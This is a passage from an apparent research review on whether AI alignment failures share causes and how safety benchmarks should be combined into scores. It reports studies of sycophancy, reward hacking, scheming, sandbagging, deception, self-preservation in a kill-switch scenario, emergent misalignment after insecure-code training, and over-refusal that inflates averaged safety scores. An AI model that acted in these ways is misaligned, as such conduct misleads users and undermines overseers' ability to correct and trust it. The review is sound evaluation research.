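Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered Qwen3-30B on 2,451 prompts from SycophancyEval, an existing benchmark. In one of them the user suspects that there is a secret military base under Denver's airport. They did not apply the knowledge filter here, so both agreement rates could move either way:

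| Steering | Agreement with false claims | Agreement with true claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Towards sycophantic agreement | 52.7% | 6.3% |
| Away from sycophantic agreement | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Towards genuine agreement | 50.7% | 9.1% |
| Away from genuine agreement | 49.6% | 5.3% |
| Towards or away from praise | 50.0% | 6.2% |

Steering along the sycophantic direction mostly changed agreement with false claims, and steering along the genuine direction mostly changed agreement with true ones. This is better evidence against a single mechanism for agreement, which would change both rates in the same proportion along either direction. But the effects are small. Even the strongest steering away from sycophantic agreement left the model agreeing with 45% of the false claims. The separation was also less complete for the genuine direction, which raised agreement with false claims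 about a third as much as it raised agreement with true ones.

The second benchmark, SYCON-Bench, consists of conversations in which a user keeps pressing a point. The researchers recorded the turn at which the model first gave in, from 0 to 5, and how many times it changed its position. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for steering towards genuine agreement. The number of position changes rose by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively. Neither kind of steering changed praise.

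These results support scoring sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise separately, because training a model to stop accepting false claims may not stop it from flattering people. Evaluators also need a score for genuine agreement, because a model can avoid all sycophantic agreement by contradicting everyone. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* measures both whether a model accepts correct suggestions and whether it resists wrong ones.

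### Do the kinds of sycophancy correlate across models?

Vennemeyer and colleagues changed behaviours inside individual models. They did not measure whether models that agree too much also praise too much. The best available data come from other kinds of sycophancy. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, scored 11 models on three behaviours when users ask for personal advice:

- **Validation:** telling users that their feelings or views are understandable
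- **Indirectness:** hedging instead of giving clear guidance
- **Framing:** accepting the user's assumptions without question

Each score is the model's rate minus the rate in human answers to the same questions. The published scores give these correlations across models:

| Pair | General advice | Posts by people in the wrong | The same posts, without Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation and indirectness | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
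| Validation and framing | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| Indirectness and framing | 0.93 | 0.35 | −0.04 |

The posts in the last two columns come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had decided that these posters did.

No pair correlates strongly in all three columns. With 11 models, the 95% interval for the 0.11 correlation runs from about −0.53 to 0.67, and leaving out one model, Qwen, raises the correlation to 0.48. But indirectness and framing probably go together in general advice, where their correlation is 0.93 and the interval starts at about 0.73. The correlation between two kinds of sycophancy may therefore depend on what users ask about.

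Syco-bench combines four tests of sycophancy, including whether a model sides with the user against a friend and whether it plays along with delusions. According to the benchmark's description, the four scores are generally only weakly related, and some of the tests may not measure sycophancy well.

Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini is the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic on *SycEval*, which tests whether models change their answers when users object. The reversal is weak evidence, because *SycEval* covered only three models, with rates from 56.7% to 62.5%, and the two benchmarks used different versions of Gemini. Also, in about three-quarters of the cases that *SycEval* counted as sycophancy, the model changed to a correct answer, which is closer to genuine agreement.

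In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Ye et al., 2026), three correlated factors fitted people's ratings of chatbot conversations significantly better than one factor, though there was also evidence of a single overall construct. The three factors are uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. They describe how people perceive chatbots, so they may not match the factors that explain differences between models.

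Praise needs its own measure, and Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) developed one in a follow-up, *Sycophantic Praise*. They estimate how much praise a response contains and count it as excessive if it exceeds what the user's contribution deserves, given the user's expected ability. GPT-5.4 gave excessive praise in 15.1% of responses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 12.0%, Qwen3 30B in 29.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. The rate varied more by subject than by model. Claude's was 41.9% for moral reasoning and 1.3% for economics questions.

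The follow-up also tested whether ELEPHANT's measures could replace a praise score. When two experienced teachers judged which responses contained excessive praise, the new measure matched their judgements with an AUROC of 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ELEPHANT measures reached 0.71, so they contain some information about praise but not enough to replace a direct measure.

### A shared cause in training

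Behaviours with separate directions can still arise from the same training. Developers often train models on pairs of responses, rewarding the one that people prefer. In three such datasets, Cheng and colleagues found validation in 38% of preferred responses to advice questions and 33% of rejected ones. The figures for indirectness were 58% and 54%. Training on these preferences would encourage both behaviours, even if the model produced them by separate mechanisms.

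Training against one behaviour can also reduce another. Cheng and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3-8B to prefer responses that lacked one kind of sycophancy, except where human answers also showed it. The scores for general advice are in percentage points above the human rate:

| Training | Validation | Indirectness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 73 |
| Against validation | −12 | 36 |
| Against indirectness | 6 | −4 |

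Training against validation lowered indirectness about half as much as it lowered validation. Training against indirectness lowered validation about two-thirds as much as it lowered indirectness. This spillover is far larger than the side effects of steering in the Qwen models, but it doesn't establish a shared mechanism. Responses that validate the user may also tend to be indirect, in which case the training pairs taught the model to avoid both. A developer could therefore see both scores fall after one round of training, even though steering might still change one behaviour without the other.

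### Two kinds of refusal in Gemma

Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that a single direction controls whether language models refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared how Gemma-2-9B-IT refuses harmful requests, such as requests for instructions for making sarin, with how it refuses to reveal its hidden instructions. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.25 at layer 20 of 42.

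They then used a sparse autoencoder to switch off the 250 features most active for each kind of request:

| Features they switched off at layer 20 | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of questions about itself |
|---|---|---|
| None, or random ones | 100% | 100% |
| Those for harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Those for questions about itself | 95% | 35% |

This is a double dissociation, though it rests on about 20 prompts of each kind, and half of it seems to concern the model's wording more than its willingness to comply. Switching off the features for questions about the model itself mostly replaced formal refusals with evasive answers. On a second measure, which rated compliance from 0 to 5, the score rose by only 0.20, with an interval that includes zero. Switching off the features for harmful requests raised compliance with those requests by 0.85.

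In another experiment, Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-request direction to questions about the model itself. Gemma still refused, but began to explain that answering could harm people. Words and phrases typical of harm-based refusals rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was between 1.1 and 2.2.

The separation broke down in later layers. At layer 20, switching off the features for harmful requests raised compliance with questions about the model itself by only 0.05. At layer 31, the same kind of intervention raised it by 0.65 (95% interval 0.05 to 1.35), almost as much as it raised compliance with harmful requests (0.75). Khindkar and Povarova favour two distinct circuits, but the layer 31 result fits their alternative explanation at least as well: separate components detect each kind of request and pass the result to a shared component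 that produces the refusal.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, also found evidence of a shared component. They computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in the same Gemma model, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't do. The cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet steering along any of the 11 made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts. Refusal rates that high would hide differences between the directions, but weaker steering also had broadly similar effects. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced.

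Removing one direction at a time reversed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts in a pool drawn from all the categories. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 81%. Joad and colleagues found that the features behind the directions include a small core that many kinds of refusal share and many other features specific to one or a few kinds.

Low cosines are therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms, and the main reason to score agreement and praise separately is the steering results. The shared core of refusal suggests that some changes will affect every kind of refusal at once, but evaluators still need to test each kind. Gemma refused only 55% of harmful requests when the features for those requests were switched off at layer 20, yet it refused every question about its hidden instructions.

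## Do alignment failures share a cause?

Sycophancy and refusal each involve several mechanisms. Other alignment failures, such as deceiving a user, resisting shutdown, or reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a scoring rule instead of doing the task), seem to have even less in common. If they had a common cause, one alignment score could cover them all. Two studies from 2026 measured how strongly such failures correlate across models and got very different results.

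### Two correlation studies

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 37 behaviours, including honesty, privacy protection and power seeking. Most of their 904 scenarios put the model under pressure. In one, a user wants help with a pitch for a business that spends \$150 to win a customer and earns \$60 from them. If the model objects, the user points out that Uber lost money for years too, and then mentions having raised \$2 million before. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 (the exact failure the scenario tests for) to 5 (exemplary).

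*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compares 13 of the company's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 evaluations. Different teams had built these evaluations for different purposes, with different formats and graders.

| | Petrova and Burden | Jagadeesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 24, from nine developers | 13, all from OpenAI |
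| Measures | 37 behaviours in one benchmark | 33 separate evaluations |
| Average correlation | 0.54 | 0.107 (rank correlation) |
| Share of first component | 60.2% | 28.2% |
| Share that chance alone could produce | Up to about 14% | 15–21% |

Petrova and Burden conclude that alignment behaves as a single construct, like general intelligence in people. About 95% of their correlations were positive, and parallel analysis supported one factor.

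Jagadeesh and colleagues also found some shared structure, but much less. Their average correlation is weak, but it is above 0.03, which shuffled data would almost never exceed. If all 33 evaluations contributed equally to the first component, it would explain only about 13% of the variance, by the formula from the section on general factors. It actually explains 28.2%, so most of that must come from a subset of evaluations that correlate more strongly. The component still has some predictive value. When it was computed without one of the evaluations, its scores correlated with that evaluation at 0.29 on average.

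### One judge and nine developers

Part of the gap could come from the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which may give a model with a careful tone higher scores for honesty, privacy and everything else. Petrova and Burden compared the judge's scores with people's on 50 conversations and found a correlation of 0.84. But the judge and the people rarely agreed on which specific failures occurred (an F1 score of 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). One would expect this combination if the judge's scores partly reflect an overall impression.

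The judge's bias can't easily explain the whole correlation, though. Suppose the 37 behaviours were uncorrelated, each with variance 1, and the judge added the same bonus to all of a model's scores. To produce an average correlation of 0.54, the bonus would need a variance of 0.54/0.46, or 1.17, so it would have to vary more between models than the behaviours themselves do. Petrova and Burden also had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score about 450 of the conversations. Both rated Claude models above the others by about as much as the Claude judge did, so the Claude judge's bias towards its own family doesn't explain the gap. All three judges could still favour the same style.

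The mix of developers probably matters more. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score, 4.66, and the three Mistral models had the lowest, from 2.92 to 3.16. Differences between developers account for 85% of the variance in the 24 overall scores, compared with about 35% expected by chance. Some developers evidently put more work into alignment, or do it better, and their models score higher on most behaviours. This is enough to produce correlations, as in the earlier example of two developers.

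A rough calculation shows how much of the correlation would disappear in a study of a single developer. Among models from the same developer, the overall score has on average only 24% of the variance that it has in the full sample. If the differences peculiar to each behaviour stay the same size, the average correlation falls to

$$\frac{0.24 \times 0.54}{0.24 \times 0.54 + 0.46} \approx 0.22$$

This is much closer to OpenAI's 0.107, but the real figure could be higher, because models from one developer probably also differ less in the peculiar parts. OpenAI's four models in Petrova and Burden's sample also differ from one another more than most developers' models, mainly because of GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 120B, neither of which was among the 13 models in OpenAI's own study.

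The remaining gap may come from the tests. Petrova and Burden's scenarios resemble each other, and a model that holds its position against an insistent user will do well on many of them. The evaluations in OpenAI's study vary so much that even two tests of the same behaviour may give conflicting results. Jagadeesh and colleagues found a strong correlation between two sycophancy tests, but not between EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, which both test for reward hacking. An average correlation of 0.107 therefore doesn't show that the behaviours are separate, since some of the tests may be poor measures of them.

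### The exception that may not be one

In Petrova and Burden's data, 36 of the 37 behaviours load positively on the first component, and only self-preservation loads negatively (−0.113). They interpret this as a tension within alignment, because a model has to persist in its goals to be useful but accept shutdown to be controllable. In their account, the loading is negative because well-aligned models show less self-preserving behaviour.

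But this gets the direction of the score wrong. In one self-preservation scenario, a user asks whether the model would like its kill switch removed, and the scoring instructions define a 5 as clearly supporting keeping it. Less self-preservation therefore means a higher score, so the loading would be positive if well-aligned models were less self-preserving. Taken literally, the negative loading means that models that do well on other behaviours support shutdown slightly less.

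Even that reading is too strong, because with 24 models the 95% interval around the correlation of −0.113 runs from about −0.49 to 0.30. The true relation could be weakly negative, absent or moderately positive. The scoring rules might also penalise thoughtful answers, because a model loses credit for suggesting a softer alternative to the kill switch. Self-preservation probably needs its own score because it's nearly unrelated to the other behaviours in this sample, not because it conflicts with them.

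Some of the other low loadings can be explained by saturated tests. Sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) loads at only 0.23 and evaluation awareness at 0.37, but nearly all the models scored close to 5 on both. Prefill attacks, in which someone writes the beginning of the model's answer for it, are more likely to reflect a separate behaviour, because their loading is 0.49 even though scores ranged from 1.80 to 4.76.

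### When a safety score measures capability

A general alignment factor could also just be general capability. In Petrova and Burden's study, the factor correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across the 19 models that had both scores. Capability would account for about 52% of the variance in the alignment factor, though with so few models the true share could be anywhere from 16% to 78%. If capability affects the behaviours only through the general factor, adjusting for capability would lower the average correlation between behaviours from 0.54 to about 0.36.

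The business pitch shows how such an overlap can arise. To object to the plan, a model has to recognize that the business loses money on each customer. A model that misses this will fail the sycophancy test even if it has no tendency to please the user.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had already looked for this problem in existing safety tests in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They computed a capability score for each model from the first principal component of a dozen ordinary benchmarks, which captured 71% of the variance among 26 chat models (models trained further to hold conversations). They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety test.

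MT-Bench, a conversation test meant to measure alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability and 0.80 with training computation. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with each other at only 0.68 on average, so by this standard MT-Bench was at least as good a capability test as they were. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that about half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Some others correlated negatively. More capable models scored worse on sycophancy because they flattered users more. They also scored worse on a test of hazardous knowledge, which is unsurprising, since a model that knows more in general tends to know more about weapons.

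They recommend working on problems that don't go away as models improve. That advice assumes the correlations will hold for future models, and a commenter on the post, shash42, doubted that they would. More capable models tend to be newer, and developers may have done more safety work on them. The correlation would then reflect how the field has developed rather than how safety depends on capability. For example, if developers started removing hazardous knowledge from their best models, the negative correlation on the hazardous-knowledge test would turn positive. Someone could also deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with extra safety training.

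adamk, one of the researchers, largely agreed. He replied that the correlations depend on the choice of models and don't establish a cause, and that the method makes most sense for models of the same class or even the same family. The conference version of the study, which used 24 base models (models without the additional chat training) and 22 chat models, shows how much the class can matter. Ren and colleagues report these correlations with capability, where a positive value means that more capable models are safer:

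| Safety test | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (direct harmful requests) | −0.51 | 0.08 |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | −0.32 | 0.18 |
| Anthropic's discrimination test | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| BBQ (bias in ambiguous questions) | 0.25 | 0.29 |

More capable base models were worse at resisting harmful requests, but this relation disappeared among chat models, plausibly because chat training teaches models to refuse. The relation between capability and the two bias tests in the last rows hardly changed.

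The relation can also change over time. adamk and colleagues noted that truthfulness tests had become more correlated with scale as models improved, and they predicted the same for sycophancy. Petrova and Burden's results fit that prediction. Resistance to sycophancy loads at 0.89 on their general factor, which correlates at 0.72 with capability. If the factor accounts for the whole relation, resistance to sycophancy correlates with capability at about 0.64. The tests and models both differ from those of 2024, so this is only weak evidence that the sign has changed.

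Whether evaluators should restrict a study to one developer's models or include as many developers as possible depends on what they want to know. A buyer choosing between companies' models cares about differences between developers, which Petrova and Burden's correlations include. A developer that wants to know whether one of its own alignment tests can replace another should look at its own models, as OpenAI did. Adjusting for capability had a smaller absolute effect in OpenAI's study. When Jagadeesh and colleagues subtracted the part of each alignment score that science, mathematics and programming results predicted, the average correlation fell from 0.107 to 0.063, still above chance. The first component's share of the variance hardly changed, at 28.8%.

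### Honesty without accuracy

The best way to deal with the overlap may be to build a better test instead of adjusting the scores afterwards. If a model repeats a common misconception that it believes, it is inaccurate but not lying. TruthfulQA, an older benchmark of common misconceptions, doesn't separate inaccuracy from lying, and it was among the tests that correlated highly with capability in 2024. adamk and colleagues suggested replacing such tests with ones that measure honesty or calibration alone.

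Ren and several of the same colleagues later built MASK, a benchmark designed to separate honesty from accuracy. According to Petrova and Burden, MASK results show no correlation between honesty and general capability. In their own results, however, honesty loads at 0.87 on the general factor, which would imply a correlation with capability of about 0.63. One possible reason for the difference is that their scenarios, such as the business pitch, reward models for noticing problems as well as for being honest about them. Whether honesty belongs in a cluster with capability may therefore depend almost entirely on how the evaluator measures it.

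### OpenAI's training experiment

Jagadeesh and colleagues also used training to test whether improving some behaviours improves others. They wrote descriptions of 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) and fairness. A language model generated difficult conversations for each trait in 12 domains, from health to engineering, with criteria for a good answer. For the trait of caution about possible harm, a conversation might be about taking a patient off a drug safely or installing a risky firmware update in stages.

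They trained two models by reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation. One received OpenAI's standard training mix. For the other, they replaced 5% of the mix with the new conversations and rewarded answers that showed the traits. They then compared the two models on 53 public and internal evaluations covering deception, reward hacking, scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals), safety and health. All 53 were built independently of the new conversations.

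The model with trait training did better on 44 of the 53 evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. On 16 evaluations drawn from real user traffic, where a model is less likely to recognise a test, it did better on 14, but the average gain was only 3.6 points.

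The new conversations alone don't explain the gains. Trait training improved seven of ten representative evaluations, but another model trained on the same conversations and rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions didn't improve significantly on any of them. This is a strong control because the only intended difference is what the training rewarded.

Another version used only health conversations for the 5%. It did better than the standard model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with 14 significant improvements and one significant decline. On programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding reward hacks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.60 to 0.66. Conversely, a model whose trait conversations excluded health and science still improved on health evaluations.

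### What else changed

Trait training also raised the model's refusal rate, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. A model that declines a dubious request will often pass an alignment test, so some of the gains could come from refusals alone. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only answers to questions that neither model had refused. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

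That average makes the transfer look larger than it was, because seven of the 20 evaluations measure traits that the researchers trained directly. The average gain on the other 13 is 0.061. The gain on the anti-scheming evaluation is only 0.002, although refusals rose from 27% to 37%. The reward hacking score improved by 0.218 while refusals fell, so caution can't explain that result. Excluding refused questions may also leave out some of the hardest ones, which the trained model was right to refuse.

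The trained model also became more capable. Its score rose by 4.7 points on GPQA Diamond and by 7.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. The researchers report this as good news, since alignment training didn't lower the model's scores on these tests. But given the findings of *Safetywashing*, it's unclear how much of the alignment gain is really a gain in capability. The two training runs may also have differed by chance. The error bars cover variation between test samples, but not between training runs.

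### One trait or many?

The health experiment shows that a model can learn to behave well in one domain and carry this over to others. It doesn't show whether honesty, resistance to reward hacking and corrigibility share a mechanism, because it varied the domain but not the trait.

One of the 15 traits is pursuing the real goal without quietly breaking the rules that make the task legitimate, which is close to a definition of not reward hacking. If the health conversations rewarded this trait, for example by favouring a model that doesn't skip a required safety check, the improvement on reward hacking in programming would be the same trait in a new setting. Similarly, the deception evaluations may test the truthfulness that training rewarded directly. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that training and evaluation may share such features, and they consider this part of their hypothesis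 that a few broad tendencies govern a large number of alignment tests.

Two explanations therefore fit. In the first, a single tendency to behave well affects all 15 traits, and training strengthened it. In the second, the traits depend on separate mechanisms, and training strengthened each mechanism because it rewarded each trait. To tell these apart, a researcher could train on truthfulness alone, using conversations where corrigibility never comes up, and then measure corrigibility. Only the first explanation predicts that it would clearly improve. Repeating this for all 15 traits would show how training on each one affects the others.

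### When narrow training makes a model worse

Research on emergent misalignment comes closer to that test, but with harmful behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then expressed disturbing views, including a willingness to harm people, when answering questions unrelated to code, although the training data contained no such views. Training on one kind of bad behaviour seems to have produced several others.

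Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. The original researchers had relied largely on eight questions, which they chose after seeing that the answers were interesting. The models gave misaligned answers to those questions 20% of the time, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore wrote 240 unfinished sentences on topics such as violence, power and deception, and had the models complete them. As a control, they trained copies of the same models on secure code.

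Two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy trained on secure code continued with "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so in both training runs. Each has more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in only one run. Across all 13 models, size correlated at 0.67 with the severity of the effect.

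The amount of training mattered as well. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its skill at writing insecure code after eight steps, with no significant misalignment. After 40 steps the misalignment was severe. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. A researcher who stopped early would report a dissociation between insecure coding and general misalignment, while one who stopped later would report a large spillover. (No significant misalignment doesn't mean none, so the early checkpoints may not be entirely clean.)

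The training data matter even more. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models they tested became misaligned on the 240 sentences. This is weaker evidence of a shared cause than it seems, because many of the sentences are about harm and safety, and reckless medical advice itself disregards safety. The training data and the test sentences therefore partly cover the same thing, as in OpenAI's experiment.

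### Misaligned but truthful

If emergent misalignment came from a general turn towards bad behaviour, the affected models should also become less truthful. Schreiber and Goldstein checked this with TruthfulQA. After training on insecure code, seven of about 25 combinations of model and training run became misaligned, 13 became less truthful, and five did both. If the two effects were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 3.6 (7 × 13/25), so an overlap of five is well within the range of chance.

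These counts are crude because an effect just short of significance counts as no effect. TruthfulQA scores can also fall because a model loses knowledge, although the comparison with secure code should remove most of that effect. Still, an evaluator who tested only one of the two would have missed many of the affected models.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in Qwen2.5-14B. After training on risky financial advice, the model began to give harmful answers to harmless questions, but it showed no strong increase in compliance with harmful requests on StrongREJECT, a standard test. A refusal test would therefore not have revealed the problem.

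Their main concern was how easily superficial features of the data can change the result. They trained the model on risky advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had no effect. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. The model's apparent resistance to the second round seems to have come from the length of the answers.

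Earlier work had also reported a sudden change inside the model at the moment it became misaligned. Rao and colleagues looked for this change by tracking the direction in which the trained weights moved. They found one sharp turn in the first phase, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers or recur in later phases. They studied only one model in detail, and they don't claim that emergent misalignment isn't real.

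### The persona explanation

Training on insecure code can make a model talk about violence. One proposed explanation is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of character from their training text, and that later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant. Someone who secretly writes insecure code is probably malicious in other ways too, so training on such code would make a malicious character more likely, and the model's answers on other topics would change to match.

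Jagadeesh and colleagues describe two findings that support this. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified directions in a model's activations that correspond to toxic characters, and steering along them increased bad behaviour across a wide range of tasks. Another OpenAI study found that training on bad advice suppressed features associated with a helpful assistant, and that reactivating these features restored good behaviour. The second finding resembles the rescue test from the section on interventions, so it is better evidence than steering alone that the model normally uses these features.

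Experiments with "inoculation" also support the persona explanation. Researchers kept the bad behaviour in the training data but told the model during training that it should misbehave. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%. The persona explanation predicts a reduction because writing insecure code on request is weak evidence of the writer's character. If the insecure code itself were responsible, the instruction shouldn't matter so much.

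A shared persona would be a common cause of many alignment failures, but not the only cause of any of them. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models to give bad medical advice, one of which had already had the beneficial-trait training. Both got much worse on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, where the model with the trait training lost 0.31 and the other lost 0.35. On a test of general misalignment, the model with the trait training lost only 0.08, while the other lost 0.36. So a model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming much worse in general. The comparison doesn't show that the traits protected the first model, because the second had had no reinforcement learning.

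### Weak correlation with wide transfer

OpenAI's study found an average correlation of only 0.107 between alignment evaluations, and also a training method that improved 44 of 53 of them. These results can both be right. Suppose a model's score on evaluation $i$ is

$$x_i = g + u_i$$

where $g$ is a general tendency to behave well and $u_i$ is everything peculiar to that evaluation. If $g$ has a variance of 0.12 across the company's released models and each $u_i$ has a variance of 1, any two evaluations correlate at 0.12/1.12, or 0.107. The released models differ little in $g$, perhaps because they all went through similar alignment training. But if new training raises $g$ by 0.5, every score rises by 0.5, which is nearly half a standard deviation. The correlation depends on how much the existing models differ in $g$, while the transfer depends on how far the new training moves it.

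The weak correlation and wide improvement fit a shared mechanism, as with reading English. They also fit separate mechanisms, if the new training rewarded all of them. The correlation would then be weak because the traits are independent, and many traits would have improved because the training was broad.

Evidence from emergent misalignment favours at least some shared mechanism, because the models talked about violence without being trained to. But the effect depends on the model, the training data and the length of training, and misalignment and untruthfulness were barely correlated. A developer therefore can't infer from a weak correlation that changing one behaviour won't affect the others. A strong correlation across companies, like the one Petrova and Burden found, also doesn't guarantee that training a model to stop deceiving users will stop it from reward hacking.

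## Choosing what to combine into one score

Evaluators have to publish scores even though correlations and interventions can suggest different ways to group tests. They may combine tests that measure the same thing to get a better estimate of it, or add up tests that measure different things because the total is useful. Evidence that justifies the first kind of score does little to justify the second.

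### Estimates and indexes

This is the distinction between reflective and formative measures that came up in the discussion of human intelligence. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, explain it with questions from an American survey. Two of the questions ask people to rate their health and their satisfaction with it. Others ask whether they saw a doctor or went to hospital. If people start to feel healthier, both ratings should rise. A hospital stay last year affects how healthy people feel now, but feeling healthier doesn't change whether they had one.

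A reflective composite combines measures like the two ratings. Each score $y_i$ depends on the same underlying variable $\eta$:

$$y_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$$

A formative index is a weighted sum of parts that may have nothing in common:

$$C = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

We choose the weight $w_i$ and can judge it only by how well it suits its purpose, whereas the loading $\lambda_i$ is a claim about how strongly the variable affects a test, and it can be false.

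(Bollen and Bauldry separate formative measures that influence a real variable, as hospital stays do, from those that only add up to a convenient total. An "overall danger" score made from cyber and biology results is of the second sort.)

Suppose four tests all correlate with each other at 0.8 because they depend on one ability. Their average correlates with that ability at 0.97, and dropping one test lowers this only to 0.96. But dropping chemistry from an index of chemistry, biology and cyber skills removes its coverage of nerve agents.

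Bollen and Bauldry offer three checks for telling reflective measures from the parts of an index. The evaluator can ask whether every score would change if the underlying variable changed, whether the tests are interchangeable, and whether they should correlate. Reflective measures with positive loadings should correlate with each other, but the parts of an index need not.

Epoch AI builds its index in the reflective form, with one capability value per model. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that adding several hard coding benchmarks would tilt such an index towards coding, as extra coding tests did in the earlier coding and biology example. This gives some reason to doubt that the reflective form fits, because if the benchmarks were interchangeable, it wouldn't matter which ones Epoch AI added.

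Stenner, Burdick and Stone note in *Formative and Reflective Models* that correlations can't distinguish formative from reflective models, just as they can't reveal a shared mechanism. This is a problem for an evaluator who claims that raising the underlying ability will raise every score.

Methodologists disagree about formative measures. *Reconsidering Formative Measurement* concludes that they are not as attractive as reflective ones, while *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2015) argues in their favor. One worry is that the best weights can change with the outcome they are meant to predict. This is a problem for a risk index, because weights that predict damage from cyberattacks would be useless for predicting poisonings. Evaluators should therefore fix the weights in advance and give reasons for them.

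### What an average of safety tests rewards

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) show how a safety score can go wrong when nobody asks which kind of composite it is. They tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and ran a factor analysis on the 134 with complete scores. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Three factors explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97.

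HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusing harmful requests, and their scores correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Its scores correlate with those of the other two at −0.67 to −0.77, so models that refuse more of the harmful requests also tend to refuse more of these harmless ones.

Five of the eight benchmarks are meant to test refusal of harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard is listed as a test of over-refusal. Suppose one model scores 80% on all six, and another refuses every request. The second model scores 100% on the five refusal tests and zero on OR-Bench-Hard, so its average is 83%, higher than the first model's even though it never helps anyone. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any total.

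Their three factors may not be the right abilities to report, though, because they match the way the benchmarks are scored:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Method of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | A language model judges the answer |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A classifier or an automatic comparison of texts |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A program looks for set phrases |

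Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench test refusal, but neither belongs to the refusal factor. This may be because the factors partly reflect how the tests are scored. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) similarly found, across 56 benchmarks, that a multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests, and that free-response tests judged by a language model mostly formed their own group. Before merging or separating capabilities because of a correlation, evaluators should make sure that at least some of the tests differ in format and judge.

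### Substitutes, thresholds and fixes

A correlation can justify using a cheap test in place of an expensive one, but how much it justifies depends on how close the model is to a dangerous level. Suppose a general science test correlates at 0.9 with a dangerous capability across comparable models, and the capability becomes a concern at 2 standard deviations above average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the risk of missing a dangerous model is:

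| Score on the cheap test | Chance that the capability is above the threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | Less than 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 1.5 | 7% |
| 2 | 32% |

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives similar qualitative advice. A developer can rely on general benchmarks while a model is far from a threshold, but small gains near the threshold call for deeper tests. The report also warns that models with similar general scores may differ in a narrow field that matters for a threat.

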